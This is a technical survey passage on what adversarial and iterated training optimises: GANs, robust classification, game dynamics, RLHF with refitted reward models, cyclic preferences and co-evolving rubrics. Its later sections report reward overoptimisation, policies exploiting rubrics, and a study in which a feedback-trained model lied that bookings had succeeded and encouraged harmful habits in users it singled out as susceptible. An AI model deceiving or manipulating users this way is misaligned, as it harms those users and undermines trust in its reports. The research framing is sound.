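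In both cases, the model changes its parameters θ to lower a single number, V(θ, φ), and the adversary changes φ to raise it. Here φ stands for either the discriminator's parameters or the changes to the images. The adversary is part of the model's training environment, and whether the model's training maximises anything depends largely on how well the adversary adjusts φ as θ changes.

### An adversary at its best response

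Suppose that after every step the adversary finds φ*(θ), the choice that is worst for the current model. The model's loss is then its worst-case loss, M(θ) = V(θ, φ*(θ)). By the chain rule,

dM/dθ = ∂V/∂θ + (∂V/∂φ)(dφ*/dθ).

V is at its peak in φ, so ∂V/∂φ is zero and the second term vanishes. By the envelope theorem, the slope with the adversary frozen is therefore the true slope of M. Training is ranked, and it maximises −M. *Assisting the Adversary to Improve GAN Training* (2020) proves a version of the theorem for many parameters, assuming that both gradients exist. A related result, Danskin's theorem, also covers points where M has a kink, but in general it gives only the slope in each direction.

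For the original GAN, V is the average of ln D(x) over real data plus the average of ln(1 − D(x)) over generated data, where D(x) is the discriminator's probability that x is real. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, worked out M. If an item has probability p in the data and q under the generator, the best response is D = p/(p + q). Substituting this into V gives

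M = −ln 4 + 2 · JSD(p, q).

The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how far apart two distributions, p and q, are. It is the average of KL(p‖m) and KL(q‖m), where m = (p + q)/2 is the equal mixture of the two and KL(p‖m) is the sum of p ln(p/m) over all items. JSD is 0 when the generator matches the data exactly and ln 2 when their distributions don't overlap. Against a perfect discriminator, the generator's training therefore maximises −JSD. *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria* (2020) explains that other choices of V lead to other divergences.

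Goodfellow and colleagues also suggested training the generator to raise the average of ln D instead, because a poor generator's fakes are so obvious that ln(1 − D) is almost flat. The generator and discriminator then no longer optimise the same quantity, so the envelope theorem doesn't apply. But training still maximises a quantity if the discriminator is perfect. Each item's score, ln(p/(p + q)), depends only on the generator's probability of that item, so we can integrate item by item, as with examples weighted by their own loss. This shows that training minimises KL(m‖p).

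This can reverse the ranking of two generators. Suppose the data are half A and half B, with no C. One generator always produces A. The other produces A 45% of the time, B 45% and C 10%.

| Generator | JSD | KL(m‖p) |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| A 45%, B 45%, C 10% | 0.04 | Infinite |

The second generator is much better by the first measure but infinitely worse by the second, because a perfect discriminator gives C zero probability of being real. The alternative loss therefore heavily penalises a generator that occasionally produces something impossible, but not one that leaves out half the data.

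Goodfellow and colleagues proved that the generator's distribution converges to the data distribution if the discriminator reaches its optimum at each step and the updates are small enough. The proof assumes that the generator's probabilities can be adjusted freely. A network can adjust them only through shared parameters, so it may stop at a local minimum of the divergence. Their experiments also didn't meet the condition on the discriminator, because they trained it for only one step per generator step. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) therefore presents the Jensen-Shannon interpretation as an idealisation.

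### Worst-case images

Robust classification comes closer to the ideal, because the trainer calculates a new attack for every image at every training step. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used projected gradient descent (PGD) for this in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. PGD starts from a random change to the image, repeatedly takes small steps that raise the loss, and pulls the image back whenever a pixel has moved too far. To check whether PGD finds the worst case, they restarted it 100,000 times on each of several images. The final losses were close together, without outliers, although the attacks were far apart. A much worse attack could still exist, but these searches did not find one.

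If the attacks are close to the worst case, training should steadily lower the worst-case loss, and Mądry and colleagues observed this on both of their image datasets. The resulting classifiers were far more robust. On handwritten digits, a single-step attack cut an ordinary classifier's accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4%. The adversarially trained classifier got 98.8% right on clean images and 89.3% under the strongest attack they tried. On small colour photographs, these accuracies were 87.3% and 45.8%.

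A weak adversary doesn't give this result. When Mądry and colleagues trained a network with large single-step attacks, it came to withstand those attacks but had no resistance to PGD. The worst-case loss on the training images can also be the wrong thing to lower. In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023) point to robust overfitting, in which a classifier keeps improving on attacked training images while getting worse on new ones that are attacked. They argue that the attacker and the classifier should have different objectives, which would remove the condition under which the envelope theorem identifies what training maximises.

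### Ties between attacks

Even if an attack finds the highest possible loss, training on it can raise the worst-case loss when another attack is equally bad. Suppose that near some point in parameter space one attack gives a loss of x + 2y and another gives x − 2y. The worst-case loss is x + 2|y|, which has a kink at y = 0. One training step on the first attack, with a learning rate of 0.1, moves a model from (0, 0) to (−0.1, −0.2). This lowers the loss from the first attack but raises the loss from the second, so the worst-case loss rises from 0 to 0.3. A smaller learning rate would make the rise smaller but would not prevent it.

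Mądry and colleagues had relied on a corollary of Danskin's theorem that rules this out. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, gave a counterexample to the corollary. They proposed considering several attacks and looking for a direction that reduces the loss under the worst one. In the example, that means decreasing x. On small colour photographs, their method made classifiers robust faster early in training. But ordinary PGD training still did better on networks with the standard components of rectified linear units and batch normalisation, and they say current theory can't explain why. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) discusses the same problem for text classifiers.

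The harm in the example is temporary. The first step raises the worst-case loss from 0 to 0.3, at (−0.1, −0.2). The second attack is the worst one there, and a step against it takes the model to (−0.2, 0), where the worst-case loss is −0.2. Such errors are therefore compatible with the steady decline that Mądry and colleagues observed over longer periods.

### A win that is not an improvement

The envelope theorem covers only small steps. For an example of a large step, suppose the data is again half A and half B, and one generator produces A 60% of the time while another produces it 10% of the time. The first is much closer to the data, with a JSD of 0.005 against 0.102. The table gives each generator's original loss, the average of ln(1 − D) over its output, when the discriminator is the best response to one of the two generators.

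| Discriminator's best response to | Loss of 60% generator | Loss of 10% generator |
|---|---|---|
| 60% generator | −0.69 | −0.79 |
| 10% generator | −1.25 | −0.58 |

Lower is better, so each generator beats the other when judged by the other's discriminator. The discriminator for the 60% generator has learned that A is slightly more likely to be fake, which favours any generator that produces less A. Sign antisymmetry fails, and no function can rank the generators for jumps of this size, even though the discriminator is perfect.

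A general inequality, which follows from the definition of M, shows how far such contests can mislead. The current model's loss against its own worst adversary is M(θ). A variant's loss against that adversary cannot exceed M(θ′), its loss against the adversary that is worst for the variant. The invasion score therefore satisfies

s(θ′|θ) = M(θ) − V(θ′, φ*(θ)) ≥ M(θ) − M(θ′).

If the variant has a lower worst-case loss, the right-hand side is positive and the variant wins. A variant can also win with a higher worst-case loss. For example, the 10% generator beats the 60% one by 0.10, although its worst-case loss is 0.19 higher. Because a variant with a lower worst-case loss always wins, a model that no variant can beat has the lowest worst-case loss of all. Such a model may not exist, since if only these two generators are available, each displaces the other indefinitely.

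If M is smooth, the gap between the two sides of the inequality shrinks with the square of the step size for small steps. The 60% generator then moves slightly towards 50%, as it should. But if the discriminator stays frozen, the loss keeps falling as the generator moves past 50%, and is lowest when the generator never produces A. Goodfellow and colleagues warn that a generator trained too much between discriminator updates will lose the variety of the data.

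Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022) studied large steps in robust classification in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*. Their classifier adds up weighted features of the input, and the adversary can shift every feature by 0.02. One feature gives the right answer 70% of the time, and the adversary is too weak to change that. Each of another 2,000 features is only faintly informative, averaging 0.01 in one class and −0.01 in the other, but together they identify the class perfectly.

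If a faint feature has a positive weight, the adversary shifts its average in the first class from 0.01 to −0.01. A classifier that retrains fully on the shifted data gives the feature a negative weight. The adversary then shifts the average to 0.03, and the weight becomes positive again. Balcan and colleagues proved that such weights never settle on one sign, and that under certain conditions the classifier keeps relying on the faint features and does not converge. In their simulation, the classifier labelled 100% of normal inputs correctly but none correctly under attack. When they instead minimised the worst-case loss, written as a function of the weights, the classifier mostly ignored the faint features and was right 70% of the time with or without an attack.

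In a test with handwritten zeros and ones, they also varied how many gradient steps the classifier took per round of attacks. With one step, the two methods were about equally robust. With two steps, the robust accuracy of the alternating method dropped by 10%, and with three by almost 20%. We would expect this from the inequality, because the further the classifier moves before the next attack, the less we can infer from a win about its worst-case loss.

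### When both sides learn at similar speeds

A discriminator in a real GAN usually doesn't reach its best response before the generator moves again. The simplest example of what can go wrong is the circling game from earlier, in which one player changes x to lower xy and the other changes y to raise it. With a step of 0.1 instead of infinitesimal steps, they move to

x′ = x − 0.1y, y′ = y + 0.1x.

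Each step multiplies the squared distance from the origin, x² + y², by 1.01, so after 100 steps the distance has grown by a factor of 1.64. If the players take turns, so that y responds to the new x, then x² + y² − 0.1xy stays constant, so they neither approach the origin nor drift away.

The game xy has no best response, because the adversary can always gain by making y larger. A slightly richer game shows how the outcome depends on the adversary's speed. Let

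V = −x²/2 + 2xy − y²/2.

The adversary's best response is y = 2x, and the worst-case loss is M = 3x²/2, which is smallest at x = 0. If the adversary learns k times as fast as the model and the steps are very small, the path depends on k as follows.

| Adversary's relative speed k | Path of training |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | Spirals outwards |
| 1 | Follows closed loops |
| 2 | Spirals inwards |
| 20 | Approaches the origin without circling |

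As k grows further, x moves as it would in plain descent on M. At k = 2 training still reaches the minimum, but M rises for part of the way because x overshoots zero and comes back. But some function of x and y together improves along every path, so training of the pair is ascending. A GAN trainer can raise k by giving the discriminator more steps or a higher learning rate. Goodfellow and colleagues expected one discriminator step at a time to suffice as long as the generator changed slowly enough.

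### Separating the rotation

Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues (2018), in *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games*, split the dynamics of any such game into two parts. They put each player's slope with respect to its own parameters into one vector, ξ, and split the matrix of its derivatives into a symmetric part S and an antisymmetric part A, in which mirror-image entries have opposite signs. They call the game a potential game if A is zero everywhere, in which case all players are descending a single function. They call it a Hamiltonian game, after a formulation of classical mechanics, if S is zero everywhere, in which case the players' paths conserve |ξ|²/2. For xy this quantity is (x² + y²)/2, so the players move in circles.

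When two players compete over one number V, S contains each player's own curvature and A contains all the interaction between them. A zero-sum game therefore has no rotation if the players don't interact. In one example from Balduzzi and colleagues, one player changes x to minimise x² + y², and the other changes y to maximise it. Neither affects the other's slope, and together they descend x² − y².

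A field with an A part fails the cross-derivative test, but a ranked field can fail it too, so an A part does not by itself show that nothing is maximised. A strong A part makes training difficult, however. Balduzzi and colleagues tested a game in which one player minimises x²/2 + 10xy and the other minimises y²/2 − 10xy. Each step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the squared distance from the origin by (1 − η)² + 100η². This factor is 0.99, 1.04 and 1.81 at the three learning rates they tried, 0.01, 0.032 and 0.1, so gradient descent converged very slowly at the first rate and diverged at the other two.

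One remedy is to strengthen S. Besides the discriminator's output, generators often have a fixed loss, such as a penalty for differences between an original image and its reconstruction. With a step size of 0.1, adding a fixed loss of x²/4 to xy turns the outward spiral into an inward one, and the distance from the origin falls to about an eighth of its initial value in 100 steps.

Other remedies change the update. Balduzzi and colleagues add a multiple of Aᵀξ to the slopes, where Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns exchanged. In the game xy this extra term is (x, y), so subtracting it pulls both players straight towards the origin. The extragradient method has each player take a trial step, measure the slope there, and apply that slope from the starting point. For xy with step 0.1, this gives

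x′ = 0.99x − 0.1y, y′ = 0.99y + 0.1x.

The squared distance now shrinks by 1% at each step instead of growing by 1%. Optimistic mirror descent gets a similar effect without the trial step by using twice the current slope minus the previous one. Milionis and colleagues list both methods as provably convergent in zero-sum games, though the proofs cover restricted classes of them.

Balduzzi and colleagues also tried their correction on a small GAN, using data from 16 clusters in a four-by-four grid. With plain gradient descent, the generator covered only some of the clusters and later hopped between them, which they compare to the circling in xy. With the correction, it covered all 16 within 8,000 iterations. An older method, consensus optimisation, did about as well. It adds a pull towards points where all slopes are zero, so it can lead to a point that doesn't minimise the loss. For example,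 if two players share the loss −κ(x² + y²)/2 and the pull is too strong, they converge to the origin, where their loss is highest.

### Games without a measure of progress

No correction works for every game. Letcher (2020), in *On the Impossibility of Global Convergence in Multi-Loss Optimization*, built a two-player game in which both losses grow without limit far from the origin. Both players' gradients are zero at only one point, where both losses are at a local maximum. A sensible method should not stop where either player's gradient is nonzero, or settle on a local maximum, so in this game it must either cycle or run off to infinite losses. This can't happen with a single loss function, because a continuous loss that grows without limit in every direction has a minimum.

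It follows that, in this game, no sensible method that keeps the parameters within bounds has a measure of progress (Letcher's term for an ascent function with its sign reversed). Letcher ran the existing methods, including those described above, on the game 1,000 times, and every run ended in a cycle.

*An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2023) examines whether players could always reach a Nash equilibrium, a state in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. It uses a game with three strategies per player in which the equilibria form a closed loop. If a deterministic rule left players at rest on this loop, and some continuous function was constant on the loop and fell everywhere else, the rule would shrink the whole space of strategies onto the loop without tearing it. This is impossible because the space is solid and the loop has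 a hole.

That game is a special case, since almost all games have separate equilibria instead of a continuous loop. In those games, the players can head straight for one chosen equilibrium and measure progress by their distance from it. But they would have to know the equilibrium in advance, and no efficient method is known for finding one in general. *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* proves that no rule can reach equilibrium in all games if both its steps and its measure of progress are easy to compute, unless two classes of search problem that are thought to differ are the same. These results don't apply to rules that use randomness, and they concern games in general, whereas finite zero-sum games do have convergent methods.

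Letcher left open whether GANs cycle in practice. *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria* doesn't settle the matter either, because, as Letcher notes, training can converge to a point that is not a Nash equilibrium. But another of Letcher's games is useful for separating two properties of an adversary that are easy to confuse, its speed and its ability to find the best response. In this game the model lowers, and the adversary raises,

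V = xy − x²/2 + y²/2 + x⁴/4 − y⁴/4.

At equal speeds, the players move away from the origin when close to it and towards it when far away, so they end up cycling around it. Letcher proved that the other methods also fail to converge here if their steps are small enough.

The following calculation, which is not in Letcher's paper, assumes a perfect adversary. The worst-case loss M(x) then has a single minimum of 0.25 at x = 0, where y = 1 and y = −1 are equally bad for the model. Small steps bring x to within about one step of zero and keep it there, while the adversary switches between values of y near 1 and −1. The model's training therefore minimises M, up to the size of a step.

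An adversary that only climbs the nearest slope does not achieve this, however fast it is. Suppose x is positive and y is near 1. As x falls past zero, the best response becomes a negative y, but the adversary is still on a local peak and stays there. The peak disappears only when x reaches −0.385. The adversary then moves to a negative y and x starts to rise, until the same thing happens in reverse at 0.385. x keeps swinging between these two values forever, and M repeatedly climbs from 0.25 to 0.60. Mądry and colleagues' attacks are less prone to this problem because each starts from a new random point, whereas a GAN's discriminator continues from its current parameters.

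## Reward models retrained on the policy's outputs

A reward model, like a GAN's discriminator, is a second network that scores the outputs of the model being trained. It learns to predict which outputs judges prefer, whereas a discriminator learns to make the generator's score worse. Trainers use reward models for tasks without a checkable answer, such as summarising an article or giving advice. Training with a reward model is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), though the judges are now often language models.

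In each round, the policy writes two responses to each of many prompts, and judges pick the better one in each pair. The trainer fits a reward model R to these choices, then trains the policy against R with a policy gradient method, usually with a penalty for moving far from its starting point. The new policy then writes the pairs for the next round.

R gives each response a single score. The Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952, turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

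P(y beats y′) = 1 / (1 + e^(R(y′) − R(y))).

When two outputs have equal scores, a judge has a 50% chance of choosing either one. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring output's chance to 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. Fitting R means finding the scores that make the judges' actual choices most probable.

If the trainer fits R once and then freezes it, training maximises the average of R, minus the penalty. If the trainer keeps refitting R, the policy's outputs shape the whole function that scores them, so the training environment could react to the policy in a great many ways. Whether the environment still ranks all policies depends on the judges and on what R can express.

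### What a refitted reward model measures

Suppose R can give any score to any response. At the best fit, R then predicts every response's average win rate correctly:

Σ π(y′) P(y beats y′) = Σ π(y′) p(y, y′),

where the sums run over all responses y′, π(y′) is how often the policy writes y′, and p(y, y′) is how often judges prefer y to y′. The left side increases with R(y), so R ranks responses by their average win rate against the policy's current outputs. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, likewise point out that a reward model implicitly compares each response with the data it was trained on, as a chess rating depends on the pool of players.

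### Judges with a consistent scale

In the simplest case, every response has a true score U, and judges choose between responses with the Bradley-Terry probabilities for U. With enough data, a flexible reward model R recovers U plus a constant, whichever policy wrote the responses. The constant cancels when we compare policies, so refitting R changes nothing and the loop maximises the average of U. With limited data, R is accurate only for the kinds of responses in its training data. Each round adds responses from the latest policy, which brings R closer to U for the kinds of responses the policy now produces.

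Judges may also agree on the order of responses without following the Bradley-Terry formula. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives an example in which judges notice some differences more easily than others. Suppose they prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time, and B to C 88% of the time. A is the best response, but if the policy writes all three equally often, the average win rates are 0.57 for A, 0.59 for B and 0.34 for C. A frozen reward model therefore leads the policy to write only B. If the trainer refits R once B is common, A's win rate is nearly 0.60 and B's is 0.50, so the policy switches to A and stays there.

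This loop can have a maximised quantity even though the scores keep changing. The following derivation is not from the literature, and it assumes that the trainer uses the win rate itself as the reward. Let a, b and c be the margins above 50% by which A beats B, A beats C, and B beats C. One policy then beats another exactly when it has a higher value of

(bπ(A) + cπ(B)) / (aπ(B) + bπ(C)).

This ranks all policies that mix the three responses. With four or more responses, such a ranking may not exist, as in the earlier example with four possible scores and groups of two. But if one response beats all the others and each response has its own parameter, that response's parameter can only rise, so training is still ascending.

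### A reward model that is too simple

Suppose the judges' scale is U(x) = −(x − 3)², where x might be the length of an answer in paragraphs, but the reward model can only represent straight lines. A reward model fitted to outputs near x = 0 learns the slope of U there, which is 6. If the trainer then freezes the reward model, each extra paragraph adds the same reward, and training pushes x up without limit. Refitting the model corrects the slope as x changes. The table shows what happens with a step size of 0.1, starting from x = 0.

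| Refitting of the reward model | Path of x |
|---|---|
| Never | Rises by 0.6 at every step, passing 3 after five steps |
| Every step | 0.60, 1.08, 1.46 and so on towards 3 |
| Every 5 steps | Reaches 3 at the first refit and stays |
| Every 10 steps | Swings between 0 and 6 forever |
| Every 12 steps | Swings ever more widely: 7.2, −2.9, 11.2 and so on |

Training against a frozen reward model always maximises a quantity, but one other than the judges' own scale, U. With frequent refitting, training maximises U again. If the model is refitted too rarely, training may not maximise any quantity, even though the judges are consistent and so is the frozen reward within each round.

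Large jumps fail for the same reason. The line fitted at x = 2 slopes upwards, so it scores x = 5 higher, while the line fitted at x = 5 slopes downwards and scores x = 2 higher. Either point can therefore replace the other, even though the judges clearly prefer x = 2.

Refitting the reward model doesn't help if it lacks the feature that matters. Suppose each extra sentence lowers an answer's true score by 0.1 points, but the policy's longer answers also tend to be better informed, which raises the score by 0.3 points per sentence. A reward model whose only input is length will value each sentence at 0.2. If the policy then pads all its answers equally, the longer ones are still better informed, so every refit gives the same 0.2, while each added sentence lowers the true score by 0.1.

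Trained reward models pick up such shortcuts. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested preference models on pairs of responses built to differ in one superficial feature. The models' preferences differed from those of the human majority in 39.4% of these tests.

### Experiments on overoptimisation

Overoptimisation is training against a reward model past the point where the true score starts to fall. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of human judges. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, fitted smaller proxy reward models to the labels, and then trained policies against the proxies.

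The proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. With reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the formula

d(α − β ln d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the initial one, and α and β are fitted constants. The gold score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). Larger proxies had a lower β, so their policies could go further before the gold score fell. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that others found the same rise and fall in methods that train on preferences directly, without a separate reward model.

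Gao and colleagues also used the formula to predict the effect of retraining. If a policy covers the same total distance d in k rounds instead of one, each with a new reward model, its gold score should be higher by βd ln k. This assumes that α and β stay the same and that distances add up across rounds. They expected the formula to fail if the rounds became too short. Retraining does not change the α term in this prediction, so it would not remove errors such as selecting responses that the proxy overrates by chance.

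In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic retrained its reward models on fresh human judgements about once a week. The reward models had been less reliable at high scores, where they had little data. To test whether newer outputs helped, the researchers trained two policies using about 44,000 comparisons each. The first policy's comparisons were of responses mostly from earlier models. The second's were an equal mixture of that type, comparisons of responses a reward model had picked from several candidates, and comparisons of responses from policies in the weekly retraining loop. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. Judging got harder as the responses improved, and the final reward model agreed with people on 74% of the oldest type of comparison but only 67% of those from the loop.

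Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, simulated four rounds of RLHF with a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model, a 410-million-parameter policy and proxy reward models of 70 or 160 million parameters. The gap between the proxy and gold scores narrowed from round to round, though the gains levelled off after three rounds and some overoptimisation remained. Training each reward model on the data from all rounds so far worked best. Far from the initial policy, the gold score fell below zero in the first round but stayed positive in the fourth.

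In the most reliable version, each round of training started from the original policy. When training started from the previous round's policy instead, the policy overoptimised again in the second round and did not recover. A better reward model may therefore come too late to help a policy that has already lost most of the variety in its outputs.

These simulations cover only the cases discussed so far. The gold model gives every response one fixed score, so its preferences can't be cyclic.

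### When judgements are cyclic

Suppose judges prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each with probability 0.8. No set of scores can fit all three preferences. A refitted reward model still ranks the responses by their average win rates, but these depend on how often the policy produces each response.

| Policy's outputs | Win rate of A | Win rate of B | Win rate of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% A, 10% B, 10% C | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
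| 80% C, 10% A, 10% B | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 80% B, 10% A, 10% C | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.29 |

When most outputs are A, C has the highest reward and spreads. Once C is common, B spreads, and then A again. Each round improves the policy according to that round's reward model, but over successive rounds the policy cycles through the same outputs.

The exact path depends on the update. If the logarithm of each response's probability rises at a rate equal to the response's win rate minus one half, the three rates add up to zero, so the product π(A)π(B)π(C) stays constant and the probabilities cycle forever. With finite steps, the product shrinks at each step and the swings grow.

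*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that cyclic preferences can make an iterated method oscillate in this way if each round stays close to the latest policy. One remedy it recommends is a stronger pull towards a fixed reference policy. In the example, if the reference policy writes A, B and C equally often, this pull makes training increase the product of the three probabilities until each is one third, instead of cycling.

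### How often people and models judge in cycles

A group can have cyclic preferences even if each member has a consistent ranking, which is known as the Condorcet paradox. If a third of judges rank the responses A, B, C, a third B, C, A, and a third C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. If every judge is consistent and the three probabilities are equal, they can't exceed two thirds, because a consistent ranking can agree with at most two of the three preferences. The 0.8 in the example therefore requires some judges to be inconsistent. With two thirds instead of 0.8, training would still circle, at a little over half the speed.

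*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves, for certain models of how judges' rankings vary, that the chance of at least one cycle approaches 1 as the number of responses grows. We can infer little from this alone about how strongly cycles affect training, since the result would hold even if there were only one cycle among thousands of responses.

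Cycles seem to be rare and weak in human preference data. *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (2018) found very few cyclic triples in election and joke-rating data. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* examined 15,001 human votes between pairs of 32 language models on the website Chatbot Arena. Cycles accounted for 4.2% of the variation in the results, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulations where only chance produced cycles. The difference was statistically significant, but the votes combined many prompts and voters, which can itself produce cycles.

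Language models also judge in cycles, preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) tested this with answers to everyday instructions, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) with long answers to questions, and *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026) with summaries. If a judge chose by coin flip, 25% of triples would be cyclic.

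| Test | Judge | Cyclic triples |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | 4–8% |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 21–23% |
| *LFQA-HP-1M* | GPT-4o | 4.7% |
| *LFQA-HP-1M* | Llama-4 | 12.2% |
| *LFQA-HP-1M* | Gemini 2.5 | 15.3% |
| Gupta and Kumar | Four models | 0.8–4.1% |

All of these judges are now old, and nobody seems to have published similar figures for the current leading models. Some of the cycles come from a bias towards the response in a particular position, either first or second. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) finds that a model's cyclic choices can also result from several consistent rankings that it uses at different times.

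The effect of cycles on training depends on whether they point the same way on different prompts. Gupta and Kumar found at least one cycle in a third to two thirds of documents, depending on the judge and criterion. But Xu and colleagues found none among 20 models when they averaged GPT-4-Turbo's judgements over all instructions. So cycles that point in different directions seem to cancel out when a policy's parameters affect many prompts at once. The cyclic part may matter more late in training, when a policy's outputs are about equally good. Xu and colleagues found about twice as many cycles among models of similar quality as among models that differed widely in quality.

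### Nash learning from human feedback

Munos and colleagues proposed replacing the reward model, which scores responses on a single scale, with a preference model, which takes two responses and predicts how often people would prefer one to the other. A preference model can represent cycles, in which people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Its predictions also depend much less on which policy generated the training data, because it takes both responses as input and need not compare one of them with an implicit average.

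The policy's goal is then to win against any rival. Let P(π beats π′) be the probability that judges prefer a response from policy π to one from π′. Munos and colleagues look for the policy with the highest worst-case win rate,

M(π) = the minimum of P(π beats π′) over all rivals π′.

The solution is a Nash equilibrium, and its worst-case win rate is 50%, because no policy can win more than half the time against itself. In the cyclic example, the equilibrium policy writes A, B and C equally often. The policy that writes A 80% of the time has a worst-case win rate of 29%, against a rival that always writes C. If one response beats all the others, the equilibrium policy always writes it.

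Munos and colleagues argue that the equilibrium also represents divided opinion better. They describe three types of people, in nearly equal numbers, whose combined preferences are cyclic. A policy trained on a standard reward model always gives the same response, and a tiny change in the size of the groups makes it switch to another. The equilibrium policy gives all three responses almost equally often, and those frequencies shift only slightly when the group sizes change. The drawback is that judges may get any of the three at random.

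M is a fixed function of the policy once the preference model and the set of rivals are fixed, but it isn't an optimisation principle in the ecologists' sense. With A, B and C available, always writing B and always writing C both have a worst-case win rate of 20%. Without A, the rate for B rises to 50% and the rate for C stays at 20%. So the function changes with the options, and we can't tell from M for the full list whether B or C would win.

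Training doesn't automatically increase M either. If the policy is trained only to beat its current version, it can circle around the equilibrium, just as it does with a refitted reward model. Munos and colleagues therefore train the policy against a blend of its current and initial versions. They prove that, when each response has its own parameter, this converges to the equilibrium of a game that penalises moving away from the initial policy. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) extends such guarantees to more realistic policies, and adds a stabilising step because simple self-play may be unstable.

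Related work on prediction distinguishes a single stable model from a stable mixture of models. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) considers models whose predictions change the data they predict. It calls a model performatively stable if it is approximately the best model for the data it produces, which matches the ecologists' definition of an endpoint. It finds stable mixtures without assuming that the data change smoothly with the model. The cyclic example likewise has a stable even mixture but no stable single response.

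### Verifiers that train alongside the policy

In mathematics, the judge can be a model that checks proofs. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) first trained a verifier to match the scores of 0, 0.5 or 1 that mathematicians had given to proofs. They then used it as the reward model for a proof generator. As the generator improved, its errors became harder to find, so they retrained the verifier on the new proofs.

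A verifier rewarded only for the right score could invent errors in a proof that is wrong for other reasons. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second checker, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the reported errors were real. On test proofs, the meta-verifier's average quality score for the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

In the last two rounds, this system replaced human labelling entirely. The verifier examined each new proof many times. If enough of its reports gave the same lowest score and the meta-verifier confirmed them, the proof received that score. If the meta-verifier confirmed none of the reports, the proof counted as correct. Shao and colleagues discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. They say the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgements.

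This loop is closer to judges with a consistent scale than to adversarial training, because both models are trained towards the same standard, whether a proof is correct. If the verifier's errors shrink in every round, the generator's reward approaches a fixed function. But in the last rounds the models produced the labels, and each generator's parameters were initially copied from the verifier. If the verifier and meta-verifier both missed an error in a proof, they would label the proof correct, and retraining would reinforce the mistake. The results therefore need an outside check. Expert graders judged that the final system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, which is good evidence of progress but doesn't show that any one quantity rose throughout training.

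### Rubrics that change during training

For open-ended tasks, many trainers now use rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria. A language model checks a response against each criterion, and the weighted total is the reward. A fixed rubric therefore gives a fixed reward. But *HarnessRL* (2026) notes that policies learn to exploit fixed rubrics. Also, once every response passes a rubric, it no longer separates good responses from better ones. In 2026, several groups therefore began to change the rubric along with the policy.

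Setups that retrain the reward model differ in how often the reward changes. *LegalEvolver* (2026), which trains a model to predict court judgments, holds the rubric fixed during each policy update and revises it between updates. Each update therefore maximises its own quantity, but the updates together may not maximise any single quantity. *EvoRubrics* (2026) trains a rubric generator against the policy at every training step, so no round of training has a fixed reward. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) switches between training the policy and training the rubric generator according to how informative the rewards are.

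The rule for choosing criteria determines what training maximises. Suppose a rubric has two criteria, accuracy and clarity, and always puts all its weight on the one the policy fails more often. Small steps then raise the lower pass rate, so training maximises the minimum of the two. But large jumps can fail to follow this ranking of policies by their lower pass rate, as also happens when supervised examples are weighted by their own losses. If each criterion's weight instead depends on the pass rates of other criteria, even small steps may not follow any ranking.

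Tying a reward model's scores to an outside result can restore a fixed objective. *ARCO* (2026) trains an evaluator to score every step of a long task, with a penalty if the step scores don't add up to the observed outcome. If they added up exactly, changing the evaluator's rubric would move credit between steps without changing any episode's total, so the expected return would stay a fixed function of the policy. The method also needs a penalty that keeps the rubric's language close to its starting point, because otherwise the evaluator could make the scores add up using meaningless text.

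In *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026), a rubric generator improved more when it trained on the current policy's responses than on the original policy's, and continued training on the original policy's responses could make it worse. This is evidence that judges should be retrained as the policy changes, but not that the judge and policy together maximise anything.

### Policies that change their judges

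In the examples so far, the policy has affected only what the judges see, but it can also affect how they judge. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model learned to tell users that a booking had succeeded when an error they couldn't see had prevented it. In another, it learned to encourage harmful habits, such as drug abuse, in users who wanted support for them. When only 2% of users were susceptible to such tactics, the model learned to identify them from their descriptions and behaved normally with the rest.

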